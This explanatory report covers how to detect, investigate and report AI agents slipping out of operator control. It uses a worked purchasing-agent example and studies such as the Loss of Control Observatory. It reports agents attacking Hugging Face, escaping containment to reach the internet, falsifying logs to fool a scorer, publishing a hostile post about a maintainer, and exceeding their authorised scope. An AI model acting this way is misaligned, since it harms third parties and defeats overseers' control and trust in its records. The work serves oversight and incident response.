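Some approval requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear (some reports involved both problems). Because the sample consists of reports, it can't give the failure rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that asking people for approval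 more often can lead them to turn the prompts off.

### Testing the reviewers

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a review is genuine. Suppose Wexcombe's agent places 200 orders a week and two are wrong. A careful buyer would reject those two and approve 99%, while a buyer who reads nothing would approve 100%. In a week when the agent made no mistakes, both would approve 100%. Wexcombe therefore needs to look at several signs together.

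| Sign of nominal review | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvals approach 100%, with very few edits or rejections | The agent rarely makes mistakes |
| Reviews take only a few seconds | The orders are short and familiar |
| Reviewers write fewer comments as they gain experience | There is less to correct |
| Long runs of approvals come from one person | That person handles the routine orders |
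| Reviewers miss planted errors | The errors were ambiguous |

Review time is most useful when it is too short for the buyer to have read the order. A buyer who approves 200 orders in 20 minutes spends an average of six seconds on each, which is not enough to open an attached contract. Wexcombe should count only the time the buyer has the order open, because the time since submission can include waiting. In the open-source study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined. Yu and colleagues suspect that the submissions were waiting longer in a queue.

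Planted errors test the reviewer most directly. Hsu and colleagues recommend occasionally inserting a wrong proposal among the real ones, and blocking it from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. Wexcombe might plant an order for ten times the usual quantity of screws, or one that commits the company to a three-year contract. If the buyer catches 14 of 20 planted orders, the observed catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

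The errors must be ones that any competent buyer would reject, because Wexcombe learns little from a missed error if half its buyers would have approved the order after reading it carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Buyers who know about the tests may also read more closely while the tests last, so the catch rate could overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

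Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how its reviewers actually behave. If the approval logs show reflexive acceptance, they treat the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure, even if the software requires a person to approve every step. They add that an agent with a well-tested safe state, but nobody approving its actions as it works, may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human fallback.

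Giving Wexcombe's buyers fewer orders to read would probably help more than telling them to concentrate harder. Wexcombe could let the agent place small orders with approved suppliers on its own, and send the buyers only orders that involve new suppliers, large sums or long contracts, with the consequences stated plainly. The small orders would need an automatic daily spending cap, because nobody would read them.

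## What can outsiders see that the operator misses?

If a buyer at Wexcombe approves an order for ten times the usual quantity of screws without reading it, the merchant may call to ask whether the company really wants that many. The merchant doesn't know the agent's instructions, but it knows what Wexcombe normally buys.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. It cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Some of those people may have worked for the operator, so the figure does not measure the share that outsiders found.

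### What each observer holds

| Observer | What it can establish alone | What it cannot establish without the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that the agent reaches | What happened on its own systems, and when | Who or what gave the instruction |
| User | What they asked for and what the agent showed them | Steps the agent did not show |
| Cloud host | Which customer's machines sent the traffic or started new copies | Whether the customer wanted this |
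| Company that serves the model | Which account used the model, how heavily, and any text the company keeps | What the agent had permission to do |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, when and how much | Whether the payment was part of the task |
| Researchers and journalists | Whether public accounts agree, and whether similar cases exist elsewhere | Whatever the parties have kept private |

A case from early 2026 shows the limits of an outsider's evidence. An agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh could document all of this, but he could not tell whether a person had told the agent to write the post. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. But someone could have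 typed a separate instruction that day, and to rule that out an investigator would need the full record of the agent's inputs and actions.

Outsiders are better at recognising conduct that nobody could have authorised than conduct that a particular operator did not authorise. A company that finds an intruder on its servers knows that something is wrong, but a merchant who receives a normal order from an agent permitted only to compare quotes has no reason to suspect a problem.

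Cloud hosts and companies that serve models see far more than a merchant does, but Bollinger and colleagues note that they are not the organisations currently watching for AI safety risks. A host that sees Wexcombe's agent start twenty new machines will probably send a larger bill, which may still help Wexcombe notice the problem because someone in accounts has to read it.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts

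Users often describe an agent's misbehaviour on social media before anyone else knows about it. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these accounts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how the prototype processed posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

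1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, the level at which an innocent explanation is less plausible than a troubling one.
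4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. A single story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

The Observatory looks for scheming, which is covert by definition, but it also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly disobeying an instruction. Many of its incidents would not be losses of control under the practical standard, because the user noticed and could easily repair the damage.

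The score from 0 to 9 mainly measures the strength of the evidence, while a separate scale measures harm from 0 (none) to 6 (global and irrecoverable). But an evidence score of 7 or 8 also requires more serious behaviour, so a rise in high scores could mean worse conduct or just clearer screenshots. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 for evidence, one scored 8 (the matplotlib case) and none scored 9. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain some of the most damaging cases, such as deleted databases, better than scheming does.

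In a test on 52 posts, Claude's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. This is a good result, but 52 chosen posts cannot establish how often Claude raises a false alarm across 183,420 posts. If it wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, about 367 of the 895 incidents would be mistakes. People read the highest-scoring incidents, so the errors are more likely to be among those that scored five.

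The list also appears to count one event twice. A coding agent had deleted a company's database by July 2025, before collection began, and the list has one entry for an October post about it and another for a December post. A few duplicates hardly affect a total of 698, but the monthly figures follow the dates of posts rather than the dates of events.

### What a rise in reports can mean

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year by late August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of them.

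The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, and how often someone notices and posts about it. If use grows by 30% in a month and users become 50% more likely to post, the count almost doubles (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95) even if agents misbehave at the same rate. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July, which may have made people who read about them quicker to share similar experiences.

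The earlier data allow a partial check. Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. Growing public complaint about AI therefore explains only part of the increase, and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance, according to statistical tests.

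Neither comparison measures how much work people gave to agents. Several new models built for agents came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a popular free program for running a personal agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot separate greater use from a greater tendency to misbehave. They would need to know how many tasks agents carried out, and the vendors hold those figures. Even if the rate per task stayed the same, more incidents would mean more people dealing with the damage.

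The Observatory almost certainly misses most cases. A developer whose employer forbids sharing screenshots won't post one, and a hospital clerk may not have an X account. Wexcombe can still use the public reports as a warning. If other customers of the same vendor describe an agent that ignored a stop command, Wexcombe can include that situation in its next drill.

### Which traces did experts trust?

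In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues, who work with the non-profit Arcadia Impact, looked beyond social media and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They drew the list from the literature and their 14 interviews, and rated each trace on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, shared by users, of an agent disobeying or manipulating | High | High |
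| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial aim | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the extent of what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings that show gradual drift | High | Medium |
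| Leaked keys and odd activity in public code repositories | High | Medium |
| Entries in incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weaknesses in vendors' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical habits, such as a preference for certain web domains | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

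The interviewees consistently favoured the second row. If a purchasing agent writes a forty-page market analysis before buying a box of hinges, the excess may be visible in its output. But an observer has to know the task to judge what is excessive. Wexcombe's buyer knows it and the merchant generally doesn't, so this sign is more useful to operators and users than to strangers. Nonstop activity rates lowest because it is easy to imitate and ordinary software also runs all night.

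Bollinger and colleagues had the most confidence in network traffic. The most capable models run at a few cloud providers, and an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. They say that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but they also identify the cloud providers and model vendors as the companies able to see it. A researcher with an ordinary internet connection cannot watch another company's traffic. The method also fails if an agent uses a model on its owner's computer.

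The high rating for shared transcripts also deserves some caution, since Shaffer Shane of the Observatory was the study's expert adviser. The main weakness acknowledged in the study is that nobody has validated the framework against real incidents because, according to the study, none had been confirmed. However, it describes the AWS outage of December 2025 as exactly the pattern it addresses.

The study came out less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents disclosed that summer by Hugging Face and OpenAI, by Anthropic, and by the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2 on its warning scale. It reports that the incidents showed several of its indicators, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

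These cases also provide a rough test of the 12 traces. Shared transcripts would not have helped, because laboratory tests have no customers to post screenshots. Traffic to the model's host would have helped less than the study suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so the company best placed to see the traffic was the operator that had missed the problem. Unexpected connections did alert Hugging Face to the attack on it, but Services Australia missed similar evidence. The traces themselves hold up fairly well, but the cases cast doubt on whether anyone outside will be in a position to see them.

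### What public databases include and miss

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, and their totals are not comparable because they collect and count different things.

| List | Where cases come from | What qualifies | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X with a screenshot or chat link | Evidence of disobedient or covert behaviour, with or without harm | Tests, internal use and people who don't post |
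| OECD monitor | News articles | Actual harm ("incidents") and possible harm ("hazards") | Anything that journalists don't cover |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports and submissions | Alleged harm or near harm | Cases that nobody submits |
| AIAAIC repository | Public reports and submissions | Public events that cause or could cause harm | Events that stay private |

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs by far the largest list. A July 2026 copy of its monitor held about 16,358 incidents and hazards. One hazard was an open letter from economists warning about job losses. The software also logged a news story about the Observatory's July figures as a single event, in the OECD's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That entry covers more than 300 reported incidents, so counting entries would badly mislead a researcher.

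The AI Incident Database is smaller and more selective. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but entries are dated by when someone added them, which may be long after the event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it contained only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from X. An agent quietly changing a developer's settings file rarely makes the news, and the developer may not know the database exists.

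Sidhu and colleagues add that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The existing lists also have no common rule for deciding whether a fault that recurs at fifty companies counts as one incident or fifty.

### Estimating the cases nobody has listed

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes give a rough estimate of how much is missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

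Suppose one list contains 30 incidents, another contains 20, and 6 appear on both. The first list includes 6 of the second list's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is about 100.

Estimated total = (30 × 20) ÷ 6 = 100

Together the lists name 44 different incidents (30 + 20 − 6), so about 56 are on neither list. This estimate is very rough because the lists share only six incidents. A version of the formula corrected for small numbers gives 92 incidents in total, with a 95% range of about 46 to 138.

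The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to appear on the other. Suppose there are 100 incidents, but newspapers cover only 40 of them and both lists rely on newspapers. Lists of 30 and 20 drawn from the same 40 would share about 15 cases. The formula then gives 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40, which is the number of incidents in the news. The estimate omits the other 60 because they had no chance of appearing on either list.

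The estimate will instead be too high if the lists draw on different sources. If one covers developers' posts and the other covers complaints to banks, they might share only one case, and the formula would then give 600. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If a researcher fails to recognise three of the six shared incidents because the companies' names are confidential, the estimate doubles to 200.

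Public lists of AI incidents fit these assumptions badly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that its tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Every case on the tracker is therefore also in the database, so the formula would suggest that the database had missed nothing. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database also overlap because both draw on news reports. The Observatory draws on a different source but uses a different definition, so a small overlap with either might only reflect the difference in definitions.

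A more promising pair of sources would be complaints from affected organisations and the results of operators' own reviews, if both used the same definition and covered the same months. Even these would not be independent if a complaint prompted the review, as happened in some of the 2026 cases.

### Finding the operator from outside

A merchant might discover one Sunday that an unknown customer has reserved its entire stock of oak through two hundred enquiries. The merchant has a network address, an email address and perhaps a card number. Public registers show which company controls the network address, but that company is probably a cloud host. The host knows only which firm rents its machines, and that firm knows the agent works for Wexcombe.

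Each company in this chain has a good reason not to name its customer to a stranger, who might be a competitor or a fraudster. It can forward the complaint instead, which protects the customer's privacy, but every step adds a delay. Going through the bank that issued the card may be quicker, since the bank knows who holds it and can contact Wexcombe directly. An agent that never pays for anything leaves no payment record to trace, and the matplotlib agent used an online persona that did not identify its owner.

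An agent identifier would shorten the chain. Each request or order could carry a code that gives a responsible contact and refers to the task. The merchant could quote the code, and Wexcombe or its vendor could use it to find the right trajectory among thousands. A digital signature would make the code hard to forge. A trusted registry could keep the operator's name private and forward messages.

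Identifiers would work best for careful operators whose agents make mistakes through their normal accounts. They would help much less against a criminal, who would leave them out, or when an agent uses someone else's login. In that case the identifier might be missing, or the login might lead investigators to the wrong company. A missing identifier would still give the merchant a reason to ask for confirmation before reserving the oak.

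The contact also has to be someone who can act. If the code leads to a sales inbox that nobody reads until Monday, the merchant can identify Wexcombe but its oak stays reserved. The affected organisation needs a reachable contact too. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia waited more than 35 hours in an inbox for public tips. To test its own contact point during a stop drill, Wexcombe could ask a friendly merchant to telephone on a Sunday with an invented complaint, then time how long the call takes to reach someone with the authority to halt the agent.

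## How does an investigation establish that control was lost, and since when?

Suppose that on 14 July Wexcombe's finance director discovers the £40,000 payment to an unknown supplier. The purchasing system shows that the agent's account sent the money. An investigation also has to establish whether anyone authorised the payment and how long Wexcombe had been unable to prevent one like it. That inability may have begun unnoticed.

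### Preserving the evidence

Wexcombe first halts the agent and cancels its logins. The hosting firm may then offer to reinstall the agent with safer settings, which could erase the old settings and any files the agent left behind. Someone should copy both before the reinstallation starts.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face partly because it preserved the files its agents had stored with an outside company. It used a controlled process to save the files and remove them from public view, and the Hugging Face credentials were among them. If staff had only deleted the files, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same attack.

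The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October list the evidence to keep for an investigation. The first column below follows the National Law Review's summary of these practices.

| Evidence | What it helps establish | Who holds it in Wexcombe's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) | Whether the same model would do it again | The model's developer |
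| The environment, including tools and settings | What the agent was able to do that day | Hosting firm and Wexcombe |
| Sandbox and network logs | Which systems the agent reached | Hosting firm |
| Refused actions and tool calls | What the agent tried, and which limits still worked | Hosting firm and Wexcombe |
| Time-stamped, tamper-resistant records of reasoning and tool calls | The order of events | Hosting firm |

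A record of a refused action proves that a particular limit worked at a particular moment, but a company short of storage might delete such records first because the refused actions did no damage. One of the most useful records in the case comes from Wexcombe's purchasing system. On 24 February, the agent tried to add a new supplier, and the system refused because no member of staff had approved it.

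Wexcombe holds little of the rest. NIST Internal Report 8621, the November 2026 account of the agency's May workshop, addresses this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, participants noted that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records, and called for contracts with audit rights and commitments on evidence. They also stressed that organisations need detailed records of the models, agents, identities and outside services they have deployed. Without these, Wexcombe may not know whom to ask for the logs.

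### Rebuilding the trajectory

The investigator next combines the surviving records into one timeline, which may require correcting for clock differences. If the hosting firm logs events in UTC and Wexcombe uses British Summer Time, an order at 02:14 in Wexcombe's log appears at 01:14 in the hosting firm's. An investigator who missed the difference might conclude that the agent decided on the order an hour before placing it, and that someone had time to intervene. The investigator can prevent this error by finding an event that both systems recorded and using it to align the logs.

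Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that an OpenAI agent took from 9 to 13 July, grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Staff recovered the actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, then matched them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The true number may be higher, since the count includes only the actions they could recover.

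A second record also protects against falsification of the first. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the same attack from OpenAI's side in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that agents had falsified parts of the record, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and where agents explained themselves, the reviewers found that they wanted to fool the automated scorer of their test, not human investigators. A false entry can still mislead an investigator, which is a good reason to compare important steps with a log the agent couldn't reach.

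Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is more than anyone can read unaided, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. CISA's August 2026 logging guidance treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). That rule is sensible here too, so investigators can use an AI-written timeline as an index but should be able to trace every important entry to the original log.

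The agencies advise having people and a different model family check the key facts. That advice also applies here, because a related model may accept a bad explanation for the same reason the agent did. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from another developer, to help decipher what the agents had sent. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free credits for its models, so at least part of their analysis probably ran on models related to those under investigation.

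People also make mistakes. Until their third visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a project.

### Why rerunning the agent may settle nothing

Engineers often investigate a fault by trying to reproduce it. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that this may fail with AI because outputs can vary even when conditions are similar. The conditions also change. By August, the merchant's website has new prices, the hosting firm may have replaced the model, and the emails the agent read in June are no longer the latest in its mailbox.

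Suppose the agent adds an unapproved supplier in one run out of 50. If Wexcombe reruns the task ten times, the chance that all ten runs look normal is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Wexcombe would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Ten normal runs are therefore very weak evidence that the original record is wrong or that the agent is now safe.

Replaying a recording is easier than reproducing the behaviour. Wexcombe can feed the recorded actions into its repaired controls and check that they block the payment, without running the model. The agencies suggest such a replay before a restart, and Parnes recommends that customers run their own before accepting a vendor's assurance that the model is fixed. A successful replay shows that the controls would stop this sequence of actions, but the agent may find another that they don't stop.

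### Dating the loss of control

After building a timeline, the investigator compares each action with the scope authorised on that day, not with rules written later. Wexcombe's policy at the time left the choice of new suppliers to staff, and the agent's instructions contained no exception, so the agent exceeded its scope when it added the merchant. The trajectory contains no message from an attacker or an employee asking it to do so.

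| Date | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The purchasing system refuses the agent's attempt to add a supplier | The approval step still works |
| 3 March | A software update switches the approval step off | Wexcombe loses control over new suppliers |
| 16 June | The agent adds the merchant | First unauthorised action |
| 19 June | The merchant's name appears on the head buyer's weekly list of new suppliers | Someone could first have known |
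| 3 July, noon | The bank releases the £40,000 | Last chance to stop the payment |
| 14 July | The finance director finds the payment | Recognition |

The detection lag is 28 days, from 16 June to 14 July. But Wexcombe lost control on 3 March, 105 days before the agent did anything wrong. From 3 March on, the agent could add a supplier and pay it without anyone's approval, and no other check would have stopped it.

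When investigators cannot tie the loss of control to a dated update, they can still narrow the period by finding the last time a control demonstrably worked and the first time it demonstrably failed. In this case, the refusal in February and the new supplier in June are 16 weeks apart. Routine tests help narrow the period even when they find no fault. A successful test of the approval step in May would have shortened the gap to a few weeks and ruled out 3 March as the start of a continuous failure.

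Deciding when someone could first have known takes more judgement. The merchant sent a welcome email on 18 June, but it went to the agent's mailbox, which nobody was expected to read. The head buyer was expected to read the weekly list of 19 June, so that is the fairer date. Overlooked emails can look like warnings after an incident, so an investigator should ask what a competent person in that job would have noticed with the information available then. Wexcombe had two weeks to act between the list and the payment.

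OpenAI's case also has several possible starting dates. Agents left their first notes for one another in May using access that OpenAI had given them, so the opportunity existed before any agent found it. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, which is the latest reasonable date for the failure of containment. But OpenAI could still take the package service offline, and did so on 5 July. An operator can lose control over one kind of action and keep it over another, so investigators should specify which kind they mean.

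The victim's records may give another date. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the date OpenAI gives for the breach of Hugging Face's production servers. The two accounts are compatible because the reconstruction includes a first stage in which the agents worked through other organisations' systems.

### Which control or feedback failed?

Wexcombe could now blame the software update and switch the approval step back on, or blame the agent for ignoring company policy. Both explanations are true, but a repair based on either might leave the company at risk.

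The control loop in the opening section comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a system within set limits and an accident as a failure to enforce them. Barrett and colleagues use a branch of STAMP to find hazards in advance, while a related method, CAST, applies the same ideas to accidents that have already happened. In CAST, the investigator draws the control structure, including people and organisations, and asks what each part was supposed to control, what information it received, and why its behaviour seemed reasonable at the time.

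| Part of the structure | Its job | What happened | Why it seemed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing system | Hold new suppliers until a person approves them | The update switched this off | The update installed without errors |
| Head buyer | Query unfamiliar suppliers on the weekly list | Saw the merchant's name and let it pass | Until March, a colleague had approved every name on the list |
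| Accounts clerk | Pay only approved suppliers | Released the payment | The merchant was on the approved list, where the agent had put it |
| Hosting firm | Run the agent and keep its logs | Did not report the refused attempt in February | The contract did not require it to |
| Managers | Decide what the agent may do | Left it technically able to add suppliers | They relied on the approval step |

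The clerk did the job correctly, but the check compared the payee with a list that the agent could edit, so the check stopped being independent on 3 March. The head buyer's understanding of the list was also out of date from that day. An investigation that looks only for a broken part may miss both problems.

The analysis leads to more durable repairs. Wexcombe could remove the agent's ability to add suppliers, give the clerk a list that only staff can edit, test the approval step after every update, and ask the hosting firm to report refused actions.

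However, STAMP has no natural stopping point. An investigator could go on to criticise the company that wrote the update, the bank, and whoever chose the vendor. To set priorities, the investigator can ask whether each proposed repair would have prevented the payment on its own. A separate list for the clerk would have prevented it, while a better contract might only have produced a warning that nobody read.

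The method also does not explain why the agent tried to add a supplier. Barrett and colleagues deliberately leave out alignment, meaning whether a system's aims match people's. A full investigation needs to cover the model's behaviour as well as the organisation around it.

### What could each investigation see?

After the attack on Hugging Face, different investigators studied these two parts of the problem. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied why the agents behaved as they did. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so their work provides no independent review of the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

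| Investigation | Independence from the operator | What it could see | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report | None, though outside advisers validated key findings | The whole period from May, including alerts and the response | The exact prompt, and much of the raw evidence |
| METR and Redwood review | Partial | Transcripts, the models' reasoning and the message board | Earlier training incidents, attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response |
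| Hugging Face's reconstruction | Substantial, though OpenAI contributed | Its own servers and the recovered actions | Most of what happened inside OpenAI |
| Australian agencies and parliament | Independent | Their own systems, OpenAI's messages and its testimony | The agent's trajectory, except as OpenAI described it |

OpenAI's report covers the most but is the least independent, although CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate its findings. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Without those instructions, an investigator cannot fully compare the agents' actions with what they were authorised to do. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's systems.

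OpenAI invited the METR and Redwood review and set the dates it covered. Forlini gives these as 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues say the formal scope began on 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment apart from credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

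After the reviewers reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. This improved the evidence considerably, though a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The reviewers also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it should not count as an independent audit of OpenAI.

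Hugging Face could examine its own servers without OpenAI's permission. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. Its fuller report came later that month. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to that report, which refers readers to OpenAI's account for the agents' route to Hugging Face. Any agreement between the two companies about that route therefore adds little evidence. The match between the credentials each company found separately is much stronger evidence.

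Unlike OpenAI, the Australian authorities could establish what their systems were supposed to make public, but they relied on OpenAI for information about what the agent had done.

METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR does such work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but this access would address gaps in the July review. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would go further and create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents.

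### Searching for older cases

Once investigators understand one incident, they should look for others. The agencies recommend checking similar agents both for involvement in the same incident and for the same failure of control. Wexcombe should search for every supplier that the agent's account has added since 3 March, because this search starts from the missing control. Searching for other payments to the merchant would find only repeats of the known incident. If the supplier search found a courier firm that the agent had added but never paid, that would be a second unauthorised action, which could otherwise go unnoticed because no money was lost.

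In the large retrospective searches at OpenAI and Anthropic, one known incident similarly prompted a review of older records. The roughly 50 petabytes of logs that OpenAI described to Australia's parliamentary inquiry would fill 25 trillion pages if they were all plain text at two kilobytes a page. People can read only the tiny part that software selects, so the result depends heavily on its search criteria.

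The report of a search that found nothing should therefore state which dates and systems the search covered, which records were missing and which signs it could detect. Outside counts suggest that more cases remain to be found or published. The four laboratories have disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions, but Parnes's tally of laboratory reports and documented cases is over 80. METR has documented 44 incidents, including some in which agents faked results. The totals differ partly because the counts use different definitions, so subtracting one from another is not a sound way to estimate how many cases are missing.

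### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Investigators can discover old cases only while the records exist. Parnes warns that a typical 90-day retention period can end before the affected organisation learns of an incident. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal 88 days after the Medicare breach, so an organisation with 90-day retention would have had two days left to save its logs. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days. Google took about four months to confirm its case from May, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

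A 90-day limit would also mislead Wexcombe's investigation. On 14 July its records would reach back only to 15 April. The investigator would see the agent add the merchant in June, but not the February refusal or the March update, and might reasonably conclude that Wexcombe lost control on 16 June.

US federal agencies have to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Help Net Security suggests this as a reference point for private companies, which could move older records to cheaper storage. Six months would have been enough for Wexcombe but not for Anthropic's January case, which came to light about seven months later.

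Keeping logs for longer increases privacy and security risks. An agent's trajectory may contain suppliers' telephone numbers, an employee's explanation for sick leave, or a password that someone pasted into an email. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, and anyone who steals the logs gets all the data in them. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop recognised the tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to look at logging and forensic evidence for AI, but has set no deadline.

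National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these duties before an incident. Wexcombe could keep full trajectories for six months under restricted access, then delete the message text and keep a shorter record for another year. That record would list the time of each action, the tool used, the system the agent contacted, and whether the action succeeded. It would still show the refusal in February, but an investigator could no longer read the agent's reasons for trying.

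When someone suspects an incident, Wexcombe should suspend deletion of data for the affected agent and period, and set a date to review the suspension so that the data isn't kept indefinitely. It should ask the hosting firm to do the same that day, because the firm will otherwise keep deleting data on its own schedule.

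## What must be reported, by whom and how soon?

Wexcombe probably has no legal duty to report the £40,000 payment to any authority. Laws on AI incidents mostly bind the companies that build the most capable models, and mostly apply only after serious harm. Laws on cyber incidents and personal data bind many more companies, but nobody broke into a computer system to make this payment and no personal data leaked.

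### The rules and their deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, and by when | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services, 15 days from discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes |
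| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | A state office, 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority, at most 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by each country | Not in practice until December 2027 |
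| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority, immediately | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | The Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
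| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved | None of its own | Yes, voluntary |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Whoever controls the data | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority, 72 hours from awareness | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Yes |
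| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Companies in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Significant incident affecting their services | National authority, a warning in 24 hours and a report in 72 | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most essential companies | Yes, through national laws |
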